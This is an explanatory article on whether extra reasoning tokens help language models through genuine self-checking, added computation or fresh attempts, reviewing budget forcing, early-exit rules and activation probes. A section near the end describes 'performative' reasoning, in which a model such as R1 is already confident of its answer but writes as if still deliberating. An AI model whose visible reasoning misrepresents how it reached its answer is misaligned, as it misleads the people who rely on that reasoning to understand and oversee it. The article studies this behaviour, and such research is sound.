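# Whether extra reasoning tokens help through genuine checking or through added computation

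## What are the rival explanations of why longer reasoning helps?

Language models usually do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning before answering, and they often do better still when they write more. Some developers now sell this as a setting that lets users pay for more text to get more right answers. It is much less clear why the extra text helps. The model may be finding and repairing its mistakes, as phrases like "Wait, let me double-check" suggest. The extra text also gives the model more computation, and it may simply contain the rest of the solution. Which explanation is right matters for training, since rewarding length and rewarding checking could produce quite different models.

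A language model processes text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. It produces each new token with one forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the layer below produces, and the top of the stack outputs a probability for every possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

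How hard the question is makes no difference to the arithmetic in a forward pass. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, give the count for a standard language model as

N = P + 2 × layers × heads × head size × L

where P is the number of weights (the model's learned numbers) that each token uses, L is the number of tokens already in the text, and the heads are the parts of each layer that look back over those earlier tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with 16,000 tokens of text behind it, N comes to about 3.6 billion multiply-and-add operations. The model cannot linger over a difficult token. If it is to spend more computation on a question, it has to write more tokens before it answers.

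A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning trace, the text that precedes its final answer. The model ends the trace with an end-of-thinking token and then writes the answer. Often a candidate answer appears in the trace well before that token, and the model keeps writing. Experimenters can insert the token early to get an early exit, the answer the model gives from an unfinished trace, or block it to make the model continue the trace. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of control as budget forcing.

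### How much longer traces help

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, lets users choose an effort level from 1 to 100, which goes into the prompt as a line of text. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), increasing the effort from 25 to 100 raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens.

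The gain is very uneven. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% while the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Apex alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement across the eight benchmarks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller experiment. High effort raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of items that humans found hardest, but gave no clear advantage on the easiest third.

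More reasoning text also does not always lead to more success. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek's earlier V4-Flash model on 47 game-programming tasks. The model fully solved 7 at low effort, 19 at high effort and 18 at maximum effort. Maximum effort used about 51,000 more reasoning tokens per task than high effort and passed more of the individual tests within tasks, but it did not increase the number of complete solutions. The difference of one task is too small to show that the extra reasoning did harm.

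Longer reasoning does help, most strongly on hard problems and with diminishing returns. The effort setting cannot explain why, because of how DeepSeek trained it. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, DeepSeek subtracted a penalty for each reasoning token and made the penalty shrink exponentially as the requested effort rose. A low-effort trace therefore differs from a high-effort trace that has been cut short. The model may have learned to drop rechecks, skip intermediate steps or give up on second attempts, any of which would save tokens. DeepSeek says that on long agent tasks the setting governs "exploration and verification", which combines two of the candidate causes.

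### Four explanations

The most familiar explanation is genuine checking, in which the model re-examines a step or candidate answer, finds an error and corrects it. On this view, the useful tokens are those that detect or correct errors.

A different explanation is that longer reasoning allows more serial computation. Some problems consist of steps that each need the result of the step before, such as following a ball under three cups through forty swaps. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, the next forward pass can take it in at the bottom layer and build on it. Li and colleagues gave this idea a theoretical basis in 2024. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) summarises their result as showing that written reasoning can increase the number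 of dependent steps available to a model on problems that defeat shallow parallel computation. The written content matters a great deal under this explanation, because a wrong intermediate result will spoil everything that depends on it, but the model need not check earlier steps for mistakes.

Extra tokens may also help even if they have no meaning. A row of dots between question and answer gives the model more positions at which to compute, and later positions can use the internal results of earlier ones. Because the experimenter fixes the dots in advance, they can't carry intermediate results back to the model's bottom layer. The model can therefore do more work in parallel, but it can't carry out a longer chain of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that such filler tokens can help on some algorithmic tasks, though models needed dense supervision to learn to use them.

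Lastly, the extra text may contain further derivation or a fresh attempt. The shorter trace may have stopped before working out every case, or committed to an approach that could not succeed. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "recheck", which re-examines an existing result, from a "rethink", which revises the strategy or tries another route. In traces from Qwen3-8B on four mathematics benchmarks, rechecks made up about 40–58% of the steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning. Many of the other such steps changed the plan. GPT-5 assigned these labels by reading the text, so they describe what the steps look like and don't measure their influence on the answer.

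Further derivation and serial computation overlap as explanations, because a longer derivation is usually also a longer chain of dependent steps. They differ in what the short trace lacked. If it lacked serial computation, it had the right plan but put too much of it into one step, whereas if it lacked derivation, it never reached the part that mattered or followed the wrong approach.

Most of the literature uses broader categories. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, contrast a semantic-trace account, in which the facts and intermediate values in the text help, with a forward-pass account, in which extra tokens help by allowing more computation. Checking and fresh derivation both fall under the semantic-trace account, while written serial computation fits partly under both. Evidence that content matters more than length is therefore not by itself evidence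 for checking.

Wang adds the possibility that reasoning takes place mainly in a model's internal states, with the visible text as a partial record. This concerns where reasoning happens, so it is compatible with any of the four explanations. A model could in principle run a check internally and never write it down, for example. Wang also compared internal, textual and compute-only interventions at matched computing cost. Internal interventions did best on grade-school arithmetic, written plans on multi-step retrieval questions, and added computation on competition-style mathematics. The margins were only about two to three points, and every result matched the paper's own forecast, so the experiment needs independent replication. The results are still a good reason not to expect one explanation to hold for every task.

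### When a recheck is a genuine check

A recheck is any text after a step or a candidate answer that re-examines it. It counts as a genuine check if it meets two conditions:

1. Its outcome depends on whether an error is present. The model must be more likely to conclude "wrong" when the earlier step is wrong than when it is right.
2. That outcome can change the answer. The model must be more likely to revise its answer after concluding "wrong" than after concluding "right".

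"Let me verify: yes, that's correct" is not a genuine check if the model would have written the same sentence after a false step. A model can also write a sound check and then not use it to reach its answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in the earlier part of a trace and then asked the model for its answer. In one example, the verification step that followed was correct, but the model disregarded it and gave the wrong answer. In another, the model followed the verification step and recovered the right answer.

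A check can meet both conditions without finding an error. If the result is already correct, a genuine check and an empty one can both leave it unchanged. Long and colleagues classed 85–95% of rechecks as confirmatory, meaning they left the result as it was. Rechecks therefore seldom correct anything, but we can't tell from this figure how many would have caught an error if there had been one. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors and compare the results.

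### The raspberry trace

Muennighoff and colleagues print a trace that looks like a clear case of successful checking. They asked s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, how many r's there are in "raspberry". The model lists the letters one by one but leaves out one of the two adjacent r's, so its list has eight letters instead of nine and it counts two r's. When it is about to end its reasoning, the researchers block the end-of-thinking token and append "Wait". The model then spells the word correctly as r-a-s-p-b-e-r-r-y, counts three r's and gives three as its answer.

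The recount works as a check in one respect, since it disagrees with the candidate answer and the final answer follows the recount. But it is also a fresh attempt. It starts again from the question without going back to the faulty list to find where the "r" went missing, and it might well have reached three without the first attempt. It is also better serial computation, because this time the model writes out every letter before it starts counting. Finally, the recount gave the model more forward passes, and a string of dots might have helped in the same way. I think that's unlikely here, but we can't rule it out from the trace.

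The recount works partly as a check, since its result differs from the candidate answer and the model adopts it as the final answer. But it is also a fresh attempt, because the new text starts again from the question and never returns to the faulty list to find where the "r" went missing. It might well have reached three without the first attempt. The recount is also a better serial computation, because this time every letter is on the page before the counting begins. Finally, it gave the model more forward passes, which dots would also have done. Dots seem unlikely to fix a miscount, but we can't rule that out from the trace.

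The trace attributes the slip to a quick reading of the word, but the model generated that explanation afterward, and nothing links it to the actual cause. A single trace cannot separate the possible causes because all of them are present in it. Editing the trace and rerunning the model would give better evidence. Researchers could delete the first count and check whether the second still gives three, or start from a correct count and check whether "Wait" leaves it unchanged. The researchers also chose this example to illustrate their method, budget forcing, although the method did raise the same model's score from 50% to 57% on a 30-problem mathematics competition.

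### What each explanation predicts

A result can favour one explanation only if the others predict a different result. The table shows what each explanation would predict for four interventions if it alone accounted for the benefit of longer reasoning.

| Source of the benefit | Trace extended past a candidate answer | Trace cut short | Trace replaced with filler | Trace lengthened without new content |
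|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine checking | Wrong answers turn right; right answers mostly stay | Loss only on questions that a later check would have corrected | Benefit disappears | No change |
| Serial computation in writing | Gain only while needed steps remain unwritten | Sharp loss before the last needed step, little after it | Benefit disappears | No change |
| Computation without meaningful text | Gain from any added tokens | Gradual loss, whatever the cut removes | Benefit remains | Gain |
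| Further derivation or a fresh attempt | Gain where the solution was incomplete or the approach wrong; some right answers lost | Loss where the cut removes unfinished work or a later attempt | Benefit disappears | No change |

Filler and empty lengthening test whether meaningless tokens are enough to help. They can't distinguish between the other three explanations, whose predictions are the same in both columns. A failure with filler is also limited evidence, because a model that wasn't trained on rows of dots may be unable to use the computation they provide. Cutting a trace short is more informative about serial computation, if the experimenter knows where the last necessary step is.

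Checking and fresh attempts are the hardest pair to separate, since both can turn a wrong answer into a right one. It helps to look also at how often right answers become wrong. Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of questions right, and "Wait" only makes it try each one again, independently and with the same chance of success, and keep the newer answer. Out of 100 questions, about 24 will go from wrong to right and about 24 from right to wrong, so accuracy stays at 40%. To improve, the model must either do better on the second attempt or be able to tell which answer to keep. A genuine check would let it do the latter, and should produce many more corrections than new mistakes. The change in accuracy alone doesn't show how many of each there were, so researchers also have to record whether each candidate answer was right before the extra text began.

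## What happens when a model is made to keep thinking?

The most direct way to find out what extra reasoning does is to take a model that is about to answer and make it carry on. Budget forcing does this while the model is generating text, without changing its weights. To lengthen a trace, the program running the model goes through these steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning trace as usual until it picks the end-of-thinking token.
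2. The program discards that token and usually puts the word "Wait" in its place.
3. The model continues from "Wait" as if it had written the word itself.
4. When the model picks the end-of-thinking token again, the program either repeats step 2 or lets the token stand, and the model writes its answer.

Nothing in the text shows that "Wait" was inserted rather than generated by the model. The model predicts a plausible continuation of the trace, which often re-examines the answer.

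To stop the model early, the program ends the reasoning trace when it reaches a token limit. It may add "Final Answer:" to make the model give an answer.

Experimenters have more control when they shorten a reasoning trace than when they lengthen it. A token limit sets an exact maximum length, but suppressing the ending only keeps the model from stopping at that point. It doesn't determine how many more tokens the model writes or what they contain.

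### Fifteen, sixteen and seventeen problems

Muennighoff and colleagues first tried the method in January 2025 on s1-32B, the model from the raspberry example. They had built it from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, using 1,000 training traces from Google's Gemini. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The model used greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, so it gave one answer per problem, with no random variation between runs.

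Without being forced to keep thinking, s1-32B solved 15 of 30 problems (50.0%). Suppressing the end-of-thinking token twice raised the score to 16 (53.3%), and the best setting reached 17 (56.7%). The improvement had flattened out by six suppressions, and the researchers warn that suppressing the token too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

A gain of two problems is very weak evidence that forcing helps. The same model attempts the same problems with and without forcing, so only problems whose outcome changes count as evidence. In the best case for forcing, it fixed two problems and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, both would still be improvements a quarter of the time. If forcing fixed three and spoiled one, the probability of a result at least that good by chance would be 5 in 16. With no losses, forcing would need five improvements to bring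 this probability below one in twenty.

Muennighoff and colleagues give a sense of the uncertainty in another comparison on the same 30 problems. A version of the model trained on 59,000 examples solved one more problem than s1-32B, with a 95% interval for the difference of −13.3 to +20.0 percentage points, or from four fewer problems to six more. Two separately trained models probably disagree on more problems than one model does with and without "Wait", so the interval for forcing may be narrower, but it would still be wide.

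The larger benchmarks add little evidence. With budget forcing, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 56.6% to 59.6% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Some of this gain came from stopping the model. A limit of about 30,000 tokens, which makes the model give its best guess if it is stuck in a loop, alone raised accuracy to 93.0% and 57.6%. This is the whole gain on MATH-500 and a third of the gain on GPQA Diamond.

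### Where the rising curve comes from

The s1 results became well known through a graph in which accuracy rises steadily with the number of thinking tokens. The graph combines both directions of budget forcing in one line, with shortened traces on the left and forced continuations at the far right. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the two separately in s1 and four other models on AIME 2024.

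Lowering the maximum length reduced accuracy in all four models on which Wu could enforce a limit. Two of them were Qwen2.5 models with no training on long reasoning traces. Each model's highest limit was a length it exceeded on fewer than 10% of problems. Accuracy therefore rose with the limit mostly because the model had room to finish more problems. It would rise in much the same way for a model that gained nothing from thinking past its own stopping point.

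Beyond that point, s1's score stayed roughly level for the first few insertions of "Wait", rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth. When the second "Wait" was added, the model solved a problem it had missed with one, but missed another it had solved. The later fluctuations came from a single problem on which the model kept changing its answer. The results for continued thinking therefore depend on only a few problems.

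Another experiment with s1-32B gave the opposite trend. Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled traces for each question until one fell within a chosen length limit. The strictest limit, 3,500 tokens, took an average of 655 tries per question. Accuracy fell as they relaxed the limit. On one question they inspected, the shorter trace took the right approach immediately, while the longer one backtracked a great deal. They suggest that short traces tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start. If so, longer traces are a sign that the model was having difficulty, and the result doesn't show that the additional tokens caused the errors. Comparing naturally long and short traces therefore can't replace an experiment that forces the model to keep thinking.

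### What the added word contributes

If more computation were enough, it shouldn't matter what replaces the end-of-thinking token. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by suppressing the token twice and varying the replacement. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Two suppressions, no added text | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
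| Two suppressions, "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Two suppressions, "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Two suppressions, "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The row with no added text counts against the idea that extra tokens help regardless of what they contain. The model was made to continue, but it solved no more AIME problems and got 14 fewer right on MATH-500 and 5 fewer on GPQA. Adding a suitable word before it continued removed most or all of that loss.

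This doesn't isolate the effect of added computation, though, because the researchers did not match the number of tokens between rows. When the program blocks the end-of-thinking token, the model has to output its next most likely token instead. That could be a line break, followed a few tokens later by another attempt to stop, so both suppressions together would add almost no computation. It could also start a loop, which would add a lot of computation on useless text. Either way, the row doesn't show what the same number of tokens would do under better conditions.

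The ablation gives no reason to think that prompting a recheck works better than prompting a fresh attempt. "Wait", which suggests a recheck, and "Alternatively", which suggests a different approach, both led to 118 right answers on GPQA, as did "Hmm". On AIME, "Wait" was ahead by only one problem.

In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) looked for something better than "Wait". They added a new token to the vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait", and they adjusted it through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for using the required answer format. They used three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training them on the larger model's reasoning traces.

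The next table shows accuracy in per cent with up to three forced continuations and a limit of 9,216 tokens. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and the table uses a corrected version. "Critique" stands for the sentence "Critique your previous step and try again".

| Model | Test | No forcing | "Critique" | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
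| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.8 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 78.4 | 77.8 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 41.3 |

The gains on GSM8K are much too large to be due to chance, since the test has 1,209 questions and the researchers sampled six answers to each. Forcing can therefore help, but it did little or nothing for the two Qwen models on AIME. Ringel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems. They also found that the learned token produced longer traces than the alternatives, so it isn't clear whether it outperforms "Wait" because the added text is better or because there is more of it.

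The explicit instruction to critique the previous step did about as well as no forcing. This counts somewhat against the view that the gain comes from prompting the model to check. One possible explanation is that such a sentence seldom occurs in the middle of a reasoning trace, so the models continued from it poorly.

Scoring can also distort these results. Ringel and colleagues first used a program that accepted an answer only in the required format, then added a second language model to judge the answers the program couldn't read. On GSM8K, the strict program scored the 1.5B model at 66.0% without forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. With the second model added, the scores were 78.1%, 80.1% and 83.7%. The effect of "Wait" changed from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 2.0, and the learned token's gain fell from 14.9 points to 5.6. To a large extent, the strict scores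 reflected whether the model put its answer in a box, which the learned token's training had rewarded.

### Repeated forcing

A few extra rounds of thinking may help a model that stops too soon. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended thinking much further, using the same three distilled models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In one experiment, they repeatedly suppressed the end-of-thinking token and added "Wait". Accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every test. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% at its usual average of 385 tokens, 87.3% at 1,100 and 70.3% at 15,980.

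Their other design fixed every trace at the same length for a given budget, and the budgets ranged from 256 to 16,384 tokens. The program added "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early and ended the trace when it reached the budget. Accuracy declined as the budget grew. The same budget may cut off reasoning on a hard problem and pad it on an easy one. At the top of the range, nearly all of the effect should come from padding.

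Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the initial gain is an illusion. In their account, more thinking makes the model's answers more varied without making its reasoning any better. They illustrate this with a model whose answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve with variance v. The reward is another bell curve, with variance s², and its peak is a distance d from the centre of the model's answers. The expected reward is

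E = 1/√(2π(s² + v)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + v)))

This increases with v as long as s² + v is smaller than d², and decreases after that. If the answers cluster in the wrong place, some extra spread lets more of them fall near the peak, but too much scatters them so widely that fewer do. If the answers are already close to the peak, any extra spread reduces the number that fall near it.

To test whether the models behave this way, the researchers sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy in the smallest model rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, and then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level.

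The entropy measurements plausibly explain the decline, since a model that scatters its answers will lose right ones, but they explain the rise much less well. A random change is far less likely to correct the answer to a mathematics problem than to move a point on a line closer to its target. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random replacement for a wrong one would almost never be right. A model that starts at 82% also has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. For accuracy to reach 87%, the new answers must have been right far more often than random guesses would be. The text after "Wait" therefore helped in some way, perhaps by checking the first answer or by completing a derivation that had ended too soon. The original traces averaged only 385 tokens, which makes it plausible that some derivations were incomplete.

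Long traces do worse than several shorter ones that use the same total number of tokens. Ghosal and colleagues divided about 16,000 tokens among several independent traces and took the most common answer. This raised the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy by 10.1 points over ordinary thinking, whereas spending the tokens on one trace lowered it by 11.8. Voting provides a way to choose between attempts, while a single trace usually ends with whichever answer came last. Muennighoff and colleagues had reached a different conclusion because majority voting with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct never matched s1-32B. But s1-32B had further training, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sequential thinking.

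Larger samples confirm the harm to small models. One paper, which proposes a method for reasoning in fixed-size chunks, tested budget forcing as a rival method and sampled 128 answers to every question. Each trace was restarted with "Wait" up to 20 times within a limit of 32,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 29.3% to 24.6% in a 1.5B distilled model and from 54.4% to 50.1% in a 7B one. It rose from 68.9% to 70.2% in a 14B model. Each score is based on 3,840 answers, which puts the sampling error below one point, so the two falls are real for these problems but the rise may not be. The two smaller models lost accuracy on each of four benchmarks, while the 14B model hardly changed. As the number of restarts increased, the smallest model's traces grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily.

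In one trace, the 1.5B model correctly answered 113 to a geometry problem. After the first forced restart it checked its arithmetic and confirmed 113, and after the second it gave 113 again. After the third it began looking for another method, found that two of its lengths disagreed, and ended with 15. The first two rechecks couldn't improve an answer that was already right, and each additional restart gave the model another chance to abandon it.

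The pattern also appears in machine translation. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, inserted a single "wait" into the reasoning of eight models before they translated a text. The traces grew, often by 100 to 200 tokens, but 55 of 64 average quality scores fell. The scores are not independent, because they come from four ways of rating translations by the same eight models at two token limits, but very few of them rose.

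Li and colleagues had more success when they gave models a finished draft to revise. With 500 or 1,000 tokens for thinking, mid-sized Qwen-3 models consistently improved on their own drafts. Without thinking, their revisions were often no better than the drafts. The models had written the drafts with thinking turned off, so part of the improvement may come from thinking itself rather than from revising. Even so, revising a complete draft seems more promising than delaying the first answer with "wait".

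### How many answers change in each direction

Whether forcing pays depends on how often it corrects wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how many of each there are to begin with. Let p be the accuracy before a forced round, a the chance that the round turns a wrong answer into a right one, and b the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy rises only if

a(1 − p) > bp

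If a model starts at 50% accuracy, further thinking raises its score when a, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is larger than b, the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. At 82%, a must be more than four and a half times as large as b. A more accurate model has to be more selective about what it changes, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to lose.

If a and b were both fairly small and the same for every question and round, repeated forcing would move accuracy steadily towards a/(a + b), where it would level off. That could produce the flattening in s1, but not the rise and fall that Ghosal and colleagues observed. Accuracy would rise and then fall only if the rates worsened as the trace grew or differed between questions, with quick corrections on some and slow losses on others.

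A model made to keep thinking often gives the same answer. Wu added "Wait" twice to the responses of four models other than s1, with some randomness in the sampling. After the first "Wait", between 70% and 99% of the answers stayed the same. After the second, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time, and a 32B distilled model did so 56% of the time. These repetitions often began with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this". The distilled model's accuracy stayed at 77.8% throughout. The other three gained about two to three points, which on 30 problems is one problem or less. For most questions, then, the added text was neither a genuine check nor a new attempt, and the computation used to produce it had little visible benefit.

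In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) counted how often a larger token budget corrected a wrong answer and how often it lost a correct one. They ran two 32B models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 60 AIME problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and compared the answers at neighbouring budgets. They report that losses overtake corrections at about 7,000 tokens for R1 and about 5,000 for s1, and that accuracy peaks at 12,000 tokens for both.

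Their counts cannot be right as described. Each count is meant to cover all changes between a given budget and 16,000 tokens, so corrections minus losses should equal the change in the number of problems solved. Starting from 1,000 tokens, they list 142 corrections and 31 losses for R1, a net gain of 111 on a test with 60 problems. Starting from 8,000, they list 43 corrections and 61 losses, which would mean a lower score at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000, but the accuracy they report rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. The accuracies are also puzzling, because a model that gives one deterministic answer to each of 60 problems can score 55.0% or 56.7%, but not the 55.8% they give as R1's peak. The crossover at 7,000 tokens deserves little weight until these discrepancies are explained.

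Zhou and colleagues also read 80 cases in which R1 lost a correct answer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake, and in 10 the text degenerated into repetition. These categories depend on how the researchers read the traces, but they fit the geometry example, in which further reasoning led the model to reject a correct result.

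Ringel and colleagues provide more usable figures for the 1.5B model. On GSM8K, about 7% of answers were wrong with ordinary thinking but right with the learned token, and about 2% changed in the opposite direction. The model started at 78% accuracy, so roughly a third of its wrong answers became right and about one in forty of its right answers became wrong. On AIME 2024, both figures were 9%. The model got only 24% of those problems right to begin with, so it lost more than a third of its right answers.

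Repeated attempts of the same quality would correct as many answers as they spoiled. Because the researchers sampled with some randomness, two ordinary runs on AIME might have differed just as much. The imbalance on GSM8K requires either better second attempts or some ability to tell which answers to keep. One trace in the paper looks more like a second attempt than a check. The problem asks how much a farmer earns in a week by selling 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen, and the model first arrives at $7,938. After the learned token, it writes "no, let me try that again" and gets the correct answer, $294.

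## What is lost when reasoning is cut short?

Cutting a model's reasoning trace short tests the tokens it writes on its own, whereas forcing it to continue tests tokens it would not otherwise have written. If the model gives the same answer without the last third of the trace, it didn't need that third to reach the answer, even if the text appears to show further work. Most researchers run these experiments to save tokens, but their measurements also show when in a trace the model reaches its answer.

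### Two ways of finding when an answer settles

The simpler method is to force an early exit after every paragraph of a trace, which produces a series of trial answers. Unlike candidate answers, trial answers appear only because the experimenter interrupts the model. The model may give the right trial answer long before it writes a candidate answer, or it may have to guess because it was interrupted in the middle of a calculation.

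The other method reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers which answer the model will eventually give. The probe can assign a probability to each possible answer at any point in the trace without interrupting the model.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They chose multiple-choice tests, so the probe only had to pick one of four letters. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, a probe that looked at one token at a time predicted R1's final answer 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. A probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%, which suggests that the successful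 probe was reading information already in the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

The two methods sometimes give different results. In smaller models distilled from R1, probes predicted the final answer better than forced answers did. Boppana and colleagues suspect that these models have not learned to handle an abrupt interruption. If so, a wrong forced answer may be due to the interruption as well as to the missing reasoning.

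### How a rule decides when to stop

An early-exit rule computes a signal while the model is writing and ends the trace when the signal crosses a threshold. The signal has to be computed without the rest of the trace or the correct answer, so the rule uses signs such as high confidence from a probe, high confidence in a trial answer, or several identical trial answers in a row.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, use a signal that doesn't require a trial answer. After each paragraph, their program adds the end-of-thinking token and looks at the model's probabilities for the next token alone. It computes their entropy,

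H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the vocabulary. H is zero if the model is certain how its answer will begin, and larger if it is undecided. The program then updates a running mean M and a running variance V:

M ← (1 − α)M + αH

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

With α at about 0.2, V mostly reflects the last five paragraphs. The program ends the trace when V falls below a chosen threshold, which happens once the entropy stabilizes at any level.

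To judge the stopping points, Wang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers after every paragraph and counted how many were right. The stopping rule doesn't use these answers. On a question the model can solve, the share of right answers typically starts near zero, rises unevenly, and then stays close to 100%. Sometimes it levels off within the first 10–20% of the token budget. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule used 12–22% fewer tokens than giving every question the same token limit, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers simulated these exits by generating one long trace per question and working out afterwards where the rule would have stopped it.

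### Recall questions and harder questions

R1's answer to an MMLU question often seems to be fixed before the reasoning starts. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's traces once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of R1's original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. If R1 gets about 90% of the 528 test questions right, losing 3% of its performance means about 14 more wrong answers.

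On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of performance, but saved only 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA "with similar accuracy", so the trade-off depends on the threshold.

The difference between the tests is clearer from how the predictions change over the trace. As a third method, Boppana and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read R1's trace so far and predict its final answer. On MMLU, the probe was far more accurate than Gemini at the start, and Gemini gradually caught up. On GPQA, both started with low accuracy and improved together. The average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 for R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so the two tests differed much less.

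Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe shows that these passes left R1's confidence unchanged, but not whether they were checks that found nothing wrong or involved no checking at all.

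In another trace, the belief does change. The question is what a line of code prints in Python 3, and R1's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 at first rises to about 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turns to Python 3 and identifies a difference between the versions. R1's answer then changes, and so does the probe's prediction. This looks much more like a genuine check. An exit rule with a 90% threshold could have stopped R1 before that step.

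The paper's abstract says that turning points such as backtracking occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The counts support a weaker claim. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never dropped below it. These traces still had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. The timing of turning points was also inconsistent. In R1's MMLU traces, they were about twice as common shortly after a shift in the probe as at other times, but this pattern was absent on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before the shifts, and the results changed with the number of steps the researchers allowed between them.

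### Tokens after the first matching answer

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, measured how much models write after they could already give their final answer. In traces from five reasoning models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, they looked for the earliest step at which a trial answer matched the model's final one. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

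Min and colleagues needed the final answer to find the matching step. A rule running during generation would have only the trial answer, which the model might later change, so their result does not show that models could skip nearly half of their reasoning.

The first match may also be luck. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random at five points in its trace has a 76% chance of matching its final answer at least once. It could then switch to another option and return only after a long derivation, which would all be counted as redundant. The 128 answers that Wang and colleagues sampled are more informative because they show whether the model gives an answer reliably or only occasionally.

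The answer a model gives when its reasoning is cut short can match its final answer even when both are wrong. If the model settles on a wrong answer halfway through and keeps it to the end, the second half of the reasoning doesn't improve its score, but a genuine check there could have found the error. The model either didn't make such a check or didn't act on it.

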